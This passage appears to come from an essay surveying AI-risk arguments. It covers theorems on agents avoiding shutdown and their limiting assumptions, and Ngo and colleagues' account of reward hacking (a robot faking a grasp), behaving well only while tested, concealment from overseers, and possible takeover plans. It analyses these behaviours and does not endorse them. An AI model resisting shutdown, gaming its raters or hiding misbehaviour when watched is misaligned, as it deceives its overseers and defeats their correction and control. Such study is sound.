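Simple goals can also give an agent a reason to keep running, but only until the goal is met. An agent that wants to reach the end of a game level has to stay on until it gets there, but not afterward. This reason therefore doesn't support a prediction that the agent would resist shutdown indefinitely.

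The theorem also depends on its other assumptions. If every step of running brought a negative reward, the agent might prefer to shut down. If developers had included shutdown in its training, swapping the rewards might produce a goal that no longer fitted that training. Like Turner and colleagues' theorem, this one does not specify how the agent would avoid shutdown.

Later work has not removed these limits. *The Veto Variable* describes the result as replacing the assumption that agents are optimal with the assumption that they learn a goal compatible with their training. It leaves open whether the most advanced AI systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

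Another approach is to ask what developers actually reward. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an AI that learns first from large amounts of data and then from human ratings of its behaviour. The raters reward it for appearing harmless as well as for producing useful results. In one experiment, human raters were supposed to reward a robot for grasping a ball with a claw, but it learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, which only looked like grasping.

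An AI that understood how its developers supervised it could exploit such mistakes more selectively. If the developers punished the bad behaviour they noticed, the AI might learn to behave well, or it might learn to misbehave in ways they wouldn't notice. Ngo and colleagues mention simulated organisms that evolved to recognise when researchers were testing them. The organisms stopped the unwanted behaviour during the test and resumed it afterwards.

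This account helps predict the means an AI would use, because it gives a reason to expect concealment from an AI that can tell when people are watching. It is less useful for predicting how far the AI would go, since an AI could hide a small shortcut or a plan to take over. Ngo and colleagues do argue that AIs may learn goals that extend well beyond their training tasks. They also warn that the usual ways of improving a system's performance may not correct a bad goal. If an AI plans by predicting the results of its actions, better predictions will make it more competent at pursuing its goal, even if it has learned the wrong one.
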